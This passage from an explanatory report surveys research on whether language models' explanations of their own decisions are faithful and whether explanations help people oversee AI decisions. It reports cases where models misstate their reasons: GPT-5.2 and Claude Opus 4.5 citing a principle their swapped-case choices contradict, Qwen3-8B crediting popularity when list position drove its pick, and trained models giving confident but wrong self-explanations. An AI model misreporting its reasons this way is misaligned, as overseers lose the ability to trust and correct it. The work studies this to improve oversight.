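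A good test also needs cases where the hint made no difference. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses exam questions with hints and posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For the forum posts, the hint was an opinion added by the user, such as that the poster was not at fault. The researchers ran each question ten times with the hint and ten times without. In 150 cases per model and type of question, the hint raised the share of answers that agreed with it by at least 50 percentage points. In another 150, it changed that share by at most 15 points, so the model would mostly have given the same answer without it.

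The researchers then asked why the model had answered as it did, and another language model judged whether the explanation blamed the hint. They also trained two of the models on thousands of explanations of their own behaviour. These are the results for the forum posts:

| Who explained the answer | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed it when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% |
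| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining either model's answer | 100% | 100% |

On a test that included only the cases where the opinion mattered, Opus would have scored perfectly and the trained 8B model very well, but neither could distinguish those cases from the others. The trained 397B model could, though it still wrongly attributed the answer to the opinion almost a third of the time. Opus did better on the exam questions, attributing the answer to the hint in about 90% of the cases where the hint mattered and about 40% of those where it didn't.

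Success on tests where researchers plant the reason for a model's behaviour is weak evidence that a method can explain behaviour that arose naturally. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They found a similar gap for tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Such tools had helped other researchers find hidden habits deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of these tools to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to predict how edits to a prompt would change naturally arising behaviour. It did no better with the tools than when it only read the conversation.

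A planted habit may stand out because it has nothing to do with the prompt, whereas natural behaviour usually seems to be caused by some ordinary feature of the prompt. The tools often identified both the feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Hints are also becoming less useful because they influence newer models less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

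### Changing the cited factor

A more direct test is to remove the feature cited in the explanation, such as the address change, and run the system again to see whether the decision changes. Sullivan's elimination rule is the counterpart for features described as irrelevant in the explanation, since removing those should change nothing.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this test for real conversations with language models. Their software works in four steps:

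1. It gives the model tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. That model proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses each time.
4. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled that code out as the cause. Renaming only one parameter also removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended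 on the two names appearing together.

The experiments can also show that a plausible explanation is false. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it every time and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the software moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

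The repeated responses matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an answer that flips in a single rerun might reflect only this randomness. Edits can also change several things at once, so the researchers used language models to filter out unclear experiments. They repeated their main analyses without these filters and reached the same conclusions.

Changing one factor at a time can also hide a factor's influence. McDonnell imagines a lender whose system rejects an applicant for her short employment contract and her ethnicity, either of which would be enough. If an auditor changes only the ethnicity, the system still rejects her, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that ethnicity played no part. To detect its influence, the auditor has to change the factors together as well as separately.

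This software costs about $1–2 per investigation, which is affordable for an investigator but expensive to run on every routine decision. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need an explanation to learn its result. The experiments are more useful for grading an explanation method before overseers rely on it in cases they can't rerun.

### Measuring simulatability

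Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's other outputs. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers compare predictions with and without it:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. A predictor, who can be a person or another language model, sees the case, the decision and a similar new case, and predicts what the model will decide in the new one.
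3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation.
4. The model decides the new case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

The raw gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. A predictor who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

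For Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model tested, predictors were right 65.73% of the time without explanations and 69.51% with them. The normalized gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed, here 3.78 of 34.27 percentage points, or about 11%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

| Model that explained itself | Without | With | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
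|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 points | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 points | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 9.55 points | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 points | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 7.81 points | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 8.06 points | 28.4% |

Normalizing the gain can change how models rank. Gemini 3 Pro has a slightly larger raw gain than Gemini 3 Flash but a smaller normalized gain, because its predictors had more errors to correct.

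The study, from February 2026, covers 18 models and seven datasets. Six tasks were to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would quit, and the outcome of a bank's marketing calls. The seventh presented dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Every task had two possible answers. The researchers took the 7,000 pairs of cases from real data where they could. In the six prediction tasks, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The researchers used five language models as predictors.

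All 18 models had a positive gain overall, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen 3 models had larger gains, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The task mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the moral dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

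No explanation could have brought these gains to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, less than half that.

### Explanations that mislead

An average gain can hide explanations that mislead everyone. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It drove straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the stated principle can't have determined its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

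Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The measure probably overstates the harm, because it can count cases that all five would have got wrong without the explanation. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. That is mildly reassuring for an overseer worried about hidden discrimination, although the self-driving dilemma shows that such cases exist.

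### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help simply by reminding the predictor how a sensible person would reason about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5) that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
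|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every family's own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the table also shows that roughly nine-tenths of the gain could come from a model that had no information about the inner workings of the one it was explaining.

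Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change when it didn't. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 12% to 20%. This is a real benefit, but an explanation could provide it without being very specific about the model's reasons.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour, and Llama did as well as Qwen. When they repeated the test with Llama's behaviour, Qwen did as well as Llama. The two findings are compatible if a model starts with a small advantage in explaining itself, and another model can make up for it by training on enough of the first model's decisions. Karvonen and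 colleagues also suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only with more training.

### When people make the predictions

Most of these experiments use language models as predictors because they are cheap to run, but overseers are people. Hong and Roth (January 2026) tested both language models and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes/no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They changed each question in seven ways, for instance by replacing a word or adding a fact, and asked the predictors how a model would answer the new version.

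With explanations, the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge rose by about 31 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%.

This difference may exist because the judges could label an answer impossible to infer, while people had to guess. For one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance. Some of its gain with explanations may therefore come from answering more often rather than from understanding the model better.

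The participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They always saw the explanation second, so some of the rise may come from seeing the question again. Even so, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy is worrying for oversight. Hong and Roth describe participants who first predicted correctly and then changed their minds because of a convincing detail that had no effect on the model's answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the participant could apply to the new question.

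These results also show that language models are poor substitutes for people in such tests. The judge and the participants made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time.

### Explanations that leak the answer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in one test. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage of text. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

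Some explanations came from the model itself, which either reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Others came from a feature attribution method that found the sentence or word that most influenced the answer. The researchers put the result into a fixed template or had another language model rewrite it.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, across the three models |
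|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The rewritten attributions read more smoothly than the templates but helped much less than the plain sentence. Overseers who prefer fluent explanations may therefore be choosing less useful ones.

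It is less clear that the large gains reflect knowledge of the model. The judge's prompt contained both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted the passage gave the judge facts needed to answer the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model stated in its reasoning that the passage did not mention such an office, which nearly reveals that the model would call the question unanswerable.

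Hong and Roth ran two checks that help to separate these effects. For Llama 3, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain from attributions. They also gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models. This raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 for those models' own reasoning. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore again came from information about the task that any of the models could supply.

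The 2026 studies had different results on whether reasoning before the answer is more useful than a justification afterwards. The two were about equally useful in the January study, but the reasoning was far more useful in the June study. In February, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than their raw reasoning. The raw reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant part of the reasoning may have been hard to find. In the June study, both kinds were only 20 to 36 words long, and the difference in usefulness may have more to do with how much they revealed of the passage the predictor wasn't shown. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving the predictor everything the model saw.

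### Weak and strong predictors

Explanations also help less when the predictor already does well without them. In the February study, they raised Qwen3-32B's score as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The January judges showed the same pattern.

In August, Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations could make strong predictors worse. They used the results of the prompt experiments to train two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted which edits would change that behaviour. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not improve the predictions. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they did more harm to strong predictors, which had more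 correct predictions to lose.

The positive results from February came from very different tasks, which may explain why this seems to contradict them. A patient record has a short list of features, and a model can describe roughly how it weighs them. The August cases were mistakes and oddities in long, open-ended conversations, where the cause might be a parameter name or a show's position on a list. The edits were also harder to judge, because even those that had no effect had seemed promising enough to test. The February results are a better guide for a caseworker who handles routine claims, and the August results for an investigator who wants to know why something strange happened.

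Karvonen and colleagues got better results when they trained the Qwen models on a narrower task, answering yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on types of prompts they had not seen in training, and came close to Opus on held-out conversations. An investigator who already suspects a cause might therefore do better to ask about it directly than to ask for a general explanation.

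### Choosing the new cases

The choice of new cases can determine the result. If a new case is too different, the predictor needs facts that no explanation of the first decision would contain. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the same model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the weight it would give for a dollar bill. In their own tests with Qwen 3 32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as they allowed the cases to differ in more features. The June study drew its second question at random from those about the same passage, so the reasons for the first answer often had little bearing on the second.

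Real cases have a different drawback, because features that always occur together in the data stay together in the test. Suppose a predictor knows that the benefits claim with all four features went to fraud review. She reads one of two explanations:

- The address change and the mismatch caused the review, and without either one the office would have requested documents.
- The foreign account and the mismatch caused the review, and without either one the office would have requested documents.

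Only the first is true. In the office's past files, the address change and the foreign account are either both present or both absent. If the new cases come from these files and differ from the claim in at most two features, there are four of them:

| Features removed | Actual decision | Prediction from either explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late form | Fraud review | Fraud review |
| Mismatch | Request documents | Request documents |
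| Address change and foreign account | Request documents | Request documents |
| Mismatch and late form | Approve | Request documents |

Without an explanation, a predictor who always expects fraud review is right in one case out of four. With either explanation she is right in three, so the normalized gain is 67% for both. One artificial claim with the foreign account but without the address change would distinguish the two explanations, because the office would request documents, while someone using the false explanation would predict fraud review. A good test therefore needs both realistic cases and cases that separate features that usually occur together.

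### Testing a contrastive explanation against its foil

None of these studies tested whether an explanation answers "why this rather than that?" when there are several alternatives. The January and February tasks had only two possible answers, so the foil was always the other answer. The June study allowed open-ended answers but did not specify a foil. The August study tested whether the behaviour would change, not what would replace it.

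If a system can make three or more decisions, a test should check whether the decision changes to the foil, the alternative named in the explanation, rather than only whether it changes. Suppose a benefits claim went to fraud review rather than being approved, and the explanation given is an address change. A tester removes the address change and runs the system again, and the office now requests documents instead of approving the claim. A test that records only whether the decision changed would count this explanation as correct, although it is wrong about the foil.

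A tester should therefore write down the foil before the rerun and check whether the new decision matches it. The address change passes if the foil is a document request. If the foil is approval, the address change fails unless the tester also removes the income mismatch. A simulatability test should likewise require the predictor to say which of the three decisions the office will make, not just whether the decision will change.

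## Experiments on whether explanations help people oversee

A caseworker can receive a faithful explanation and still approve the wrong claims. She may not read it, or she may read it and trust the system too much. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give it to some people and a different one or none to others, then compare the groups on several outcomes. An explanation that improves one outcome can make another worse.

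### What the experiments measure

Suppose the benefits system decides 100 claims and gets 80 right. Two groups of caseworkers each check all 100, and each group sees a different kind of explanation. Assume for simplicity that whenever they overrule a wrong decision, they replace it with the right one.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 |
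| Wrong decisions overruled (of 20) | 5 | 13 |
| Decision accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Overreliance | 75% | 35% |
| Good advice wrongly rejected | 10% | 20% |

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the caseworkers accept. The two explanations would look equal in a study that reported only accuracy, although caseworkers with explanation 2 catch 13 errors instead of 5. They also wrongly reject eight more of the system's correct decisions, so whether explanation 2 is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

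Researchers measure skill by taking the AI away and seeing how well people decide on their own. An overseer who can judge a claim herself is better able to notice an error. Workload is the time and effort the job takes. Satisfaction covers what people report about an explanation, such as whether they like it, trust the system more or feel that they understand the system. That feeling is different from being able to predict the system's outputs, which simulatability tests measure.

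### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, were mainly interested in skill. They cite a study of accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only after the software they had used for years was removed. They suspected that people learn little from ordinary explanations because these justify the AI's choice without addressing what the person was thinking. So they built a system that predicts the wrong answer a person is likely to give and contrasts the AI's choice with it.

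Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The system produces its explanation in five steps:

1. It describes people and exercises in the same terms, namely intensity, goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle, flexibility) and preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). A formula scores how well an exercise suits a person, with a weight for each feature.
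2. It uses two sets of weights. The researchers fitted one to the choices of an exercise scientist and the other to the choices of crowdworkers who had no AI.
3. The exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights becomes the recommendation. The highest-scoring other exercise under the crowd's weights becomes the foil.
4. For each feature, the system subtracts the foil's weighted score from the recommendation's, using the expert's weights. A positive difference favours the recommendation and a negative one favours the foil.
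5. GPT-4 turns the differences into a short text.

The system recommends pilates for Natalie, and the foil, the alternative it is compared with, is resistance training. Participants read that resistance training may build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary, one-sided explanation also covered intensity and the indoor group setting, which don't distinguish the two exercises. The foil is the mistake an average layperson would likely make, so it may not match what a particular participant was thinking.

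The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI, and one saw recommendations with one-sided explanations. Two saw contrastive explanations straight away, which compared the recommendation with either a predicted or a random alternative (the foil). The last group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's recommendation was better than their own choice. Everyone did five tasks alone, 14 under their group's conditions and five more alone. The AI's recommendation was right in ten of the 14.

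| Group | Skill afterwards (correct without AI) | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |

The skill scores account for how well people did at the start. Participants learned significantly more from the predicted foil than from the one-sided explanation. The gain of eight percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test, though it came after only 14 tasks. Participants who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking learned more from the predicted foil than those who scored low (52% against 42%).

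The reason the predicted foil worked is less clear. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because almost any of the seven exercises is reasonable to consider. The group whose own choices served as foils did not differ significantly from either the one-sided group or the predicted-foil group, although it should have learned the most if people learn most when an explanation addresses their own mistake. It may not have done so because people in this group received a one-sided explanation whenever they had already agreed with the AI.

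During the 14 tasks, accuracy was 58% with one-sided explanations and 56% with the predicted foil. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval includes a modest loss in accuracy, so the result doesn't prove that accuracy is the same with both.

Contrastive explanations didn't reduce overreliance either, and the experiment's design helps explain why. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the crowd's most popular wrong answer, and the foil was the second most popular wrong answer. Participants therefore read a comparison of two wrong answers. A caseworker would be in the same position if the system explained why it opened a fraud review rather than approving the claim, when the right decision was to request documents.

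Some of the 58% would have chosen the popular wrong answer without any AI. But the wrong advice still lowered accuracy. On the tasks where the AI erred, people with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

The explanations of these wrong recommendations were not faithful, because the recommendations came from the crowd's weights and the reasons came from the expert's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrastive explanations can teach people a task, but it can't show whether faithful explanations would help them spot an AI's bad reasoning.

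### Showing the case for both sides

An explainer can also give the best case for each answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They call the result a contrastive explanation, but unlike the kind discussed so far, it presents two separate arguments and leaves the reader to work out how they differ.

Eighty crowdworkers, 16 per group, each judged 20 factual claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a one-sided explanation with GPT-3.5's verdict, arguments for and against the claim, or the passages together with the one-sided explanation. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. These are the participants' accuracy rates, split by whether it was right:

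| What participants saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right. If these figures held at other error rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time. An institution could still prefer to show both sides if accepting a wrong verdict does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

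Part of the effect may come from the absence of a verdict rather than the addition of a second argument. The one-sided explanation included GPT-3.5's verdict, which participants could simply adopt, while the arguments for and against came without one. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to show both arguments with a verdict, or a single argument without one.

Language models can also invent support for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. GPT-3.5 stated that he ranked third when asked to support the claim, and fifth, which is correct, when asked to refute it. A reader who knows nothing about baseball can't tell which is right. In 42% of the reasons they gave, participants said they relied on the stronger argument. In another 27%, both arguments led to the same answer, which made the choice easy.

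People shown arguments for and against a claim did no better than people shown Wikipedia passages. Reading the passages took about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation, but people did worse with the explanation when it was wrong. For a caseworker, this favours reading the payslips over reading a summary of the arguments about them.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, so by the calculation above, showing both sides is more harmful on average. A newer model may also defend a false claim more convincingly, which would reduce the benefit. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effects today.

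### Whether people read the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw which features mattered most to the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text. None of the explanations named a foil.

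As an attention test, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across all tasks, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

A caseworker who makes the same mistake as the system has little reason to read further, so she may skip any foil the system supplies.

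When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if the suggestion was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch.

Texts and bar charts made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, which is useful only if they switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the texts persuaded them without helping them judge whether it was right. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These are descriptive comparisons from an exploratory analysis, and the small subgroups make them uncertain.

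### People with AI compared with AI alone

In all three experiments, people who saw the AI's recommendations were no more accurate than the AI alone.

| Task | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an exercise, one-sided explanation | 71% | 58% |
| Checking a claim, one-sided explanation | 78% | 74% |
| Predicting dropout, all groups | 73% | 72% |

Overreliance can't fully explain why participants scored lower than the AI, because anyone who accepted every recommendation would have matched its score. In the exercise experiment, participants averaged 58%, or about eight right answers out of 14. The AI was right on ten tasks, so on average participants must have rejected its correct recommendation on at least two of them.

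These results don't show that the benefits office should remove its caseworkers. Participants in the experiments knew little about the tasks and could not call anyone to check a fact. An overseer may also prevent a few very harmful errors that barely affect average accuracy. But if the office wants to justify human review by its results, it needs evidence that its own caseworkers catch the system's errors.

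### Supervising robots, cars and ships

Overseers of agents and vehicles have to judge actions, sometimes while there is still time to stop them. Winikoff tested the plan explanations described earlier on a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. His analysis covers 104 people, who saw a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation of each action.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People who read contrastive explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly in only two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood the system better in only one. That one result is weak evidence, because it just reached significance and was one of six separate tests.

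In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who were given no explanation. Winikoff suspects that people dislike long or complicated explanations.

Winikoff counts higher trust as a good result because the systems were trustworthy. The harder test for an overseer is whether her trust falls when the robot does something wrong. His study measured what people thought of the systems, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations would help anyone stop a bad action.

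In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested explanations of self-driving cars on 101 participants and found that the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions. Winikoff also reports that, in driving research from Omeiza's group, people who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

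This fits how contrastive explanations work. Someone investigating a collision wants to know what made the difference between the crash and a safe outcome, but understanding the car in general takes far more than one contrast.

The only study here with professional participants comes from shipping. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) asked four experienced deck officers to supervise a system that steers a ship away from collisions. For each possible manoeuvre, the system adds up penalties for things such as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and leaving the planned course. It then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation compares this manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it gives only the penalty on which the proposed manoeuvre has the largest advantage.

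Suppose the proposed manoeuvre has penalties of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the course, for a total of 7, and the alternative has 9 and 1, for a total of 10. The officer learns that the proposed manoeuvre keeps a safer distance, but not that the alternative stays closer to the planned course, because the method never reports an advantage of the alternative. The exercise system is better in this respect, because it also reports the advantages of the choice people were likely to make. An overseer deciding whether to overrule a recommendation needs to know the advantages of both options.

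The officers watched videos of four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide. Jose and colleagues infer a higher workload from the officers' answers about how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly. The study had only four participants, didn't measure their performance, and had no comparison without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations improved supervision. Jose and colleagues also warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty.

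The officers' comments are more informative than their scores. One ignored the explanation of a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times in complex encounters with several ships. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three officers declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels. The system's explanation compared routes and did not include contacting other vessels as an option.

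### What a foil adds and what it costs

These results make sense if a contrastive explanation helps most when the person has a wrong alternative in mind. Someone who would have chosen resistance training for Natalie learns which of Natalie's goals it doesn't address, and can use this the next time someone wants to become more flexible. If they only see a list of the benefits of pilates, they have to work out for themselves what was wrong with choosing resistance training.

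The same explanation is dangerous when the person is right and the AI is wrong, because it gives her reasons to abandon her answer. Earlier research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. In the exercise experiment, participants who decided first and then read a criticism of their choice still accepted wrong advice 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues think that criticism of a person's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

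Unlike these participants, a caseworker can check the stated reason against the file. But people who can check an explanation may not do it well. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had the passages and a wrong one-sided explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had the passages alone, although this difference may be due to chance.

When the AI is right, an explanation that mentions a foil can lower people's accuracy, depending on how it treats the foil. In the exercise experiment, naming a foil but still recommending the AI's answer had no clear effect on accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, giving the case for both answers without a verdict lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Explanations that firmly reject the foil keep people close to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, while those that leave the question open make people less dependent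 on the AI but also lead them to reject more of its good advice.

### Why liking an explanation proves little

People don't reliably prefer contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan, including a complete list of causes, a counterfactual, and comparisons with another person or with the applicant's own past. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. In Winikoff's study, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

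One scenario suggests a reason. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered only why it used the spatula rather than tossing the pancake in the air. The explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it would not have helped anyone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all.

Preferences also fail to predict performance. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and people who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (r = −0.09). Participants whose own choice was criticised disliked this and felt less competent and less free than those who saw the predicted foil, but the two groups' learning did not differ significantly. People who saw the random foil felt as good as those who saw the predicted one, but they seem to have learned less.

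Trust is an especially misleading measure. Participants who felt more connected to the AI, a rating that included trust, were more accurate (r = 0.26) but also more overreliant (r = 0.22), probably because they followed its advice more often. If an AI is right 71% of the time, following it more often raises a layperson's accuracy but also makes her accept more of its mistakes. A company that reports only the gain in trust could present both effects as a success.

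Satisfaction still matters because overseers may switch off or stop reading an explanation they find tiresome.

### Crowdworkers as stand-ins for overseers

Apart from the four ship's officers, the participants in these studies were mostly laypeople recruited online for a short task. Nobody lost a benefit when a participant got a case wrong. A professional overseer knows more, answers for her decisions and may use the same system for years.

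Some findings probably carry over to professionals. People who check many decisions under time pressure have good reason to skim explanations that confirm what they already think. The median final choice in the dropout study took about six seconds, and the professionals who checked an AI grader in the workshops by Faas and colleagues had only about 15 seconds per answer. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experts often relied on AI much as laypeople did.

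The gain in skill is harder to generalise. A layperson choosing exercises can learn a useful fact from a single explanation, but an experienced caseworker already knows most of what such an explanation would teach. Her mistakes will also differ from those of an average crowdworker, so a foil based on laypeople's choices would often miss them. One of the ship's officers, for instance, saw no point in alternatives that involved slowing down, because crews rarely do that to avoid a collision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest building the foil from a professional's own past decisions or from official guidelines, but they have not tested whether this works or whether the gain in skill lasts beyond the session.

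Long experience with a system could also make oversight worse. A caseworker who has seen it get hundreds of claims right may stop checking its explanations, and an experiment with 14 or 20 tasks is too short to show this.

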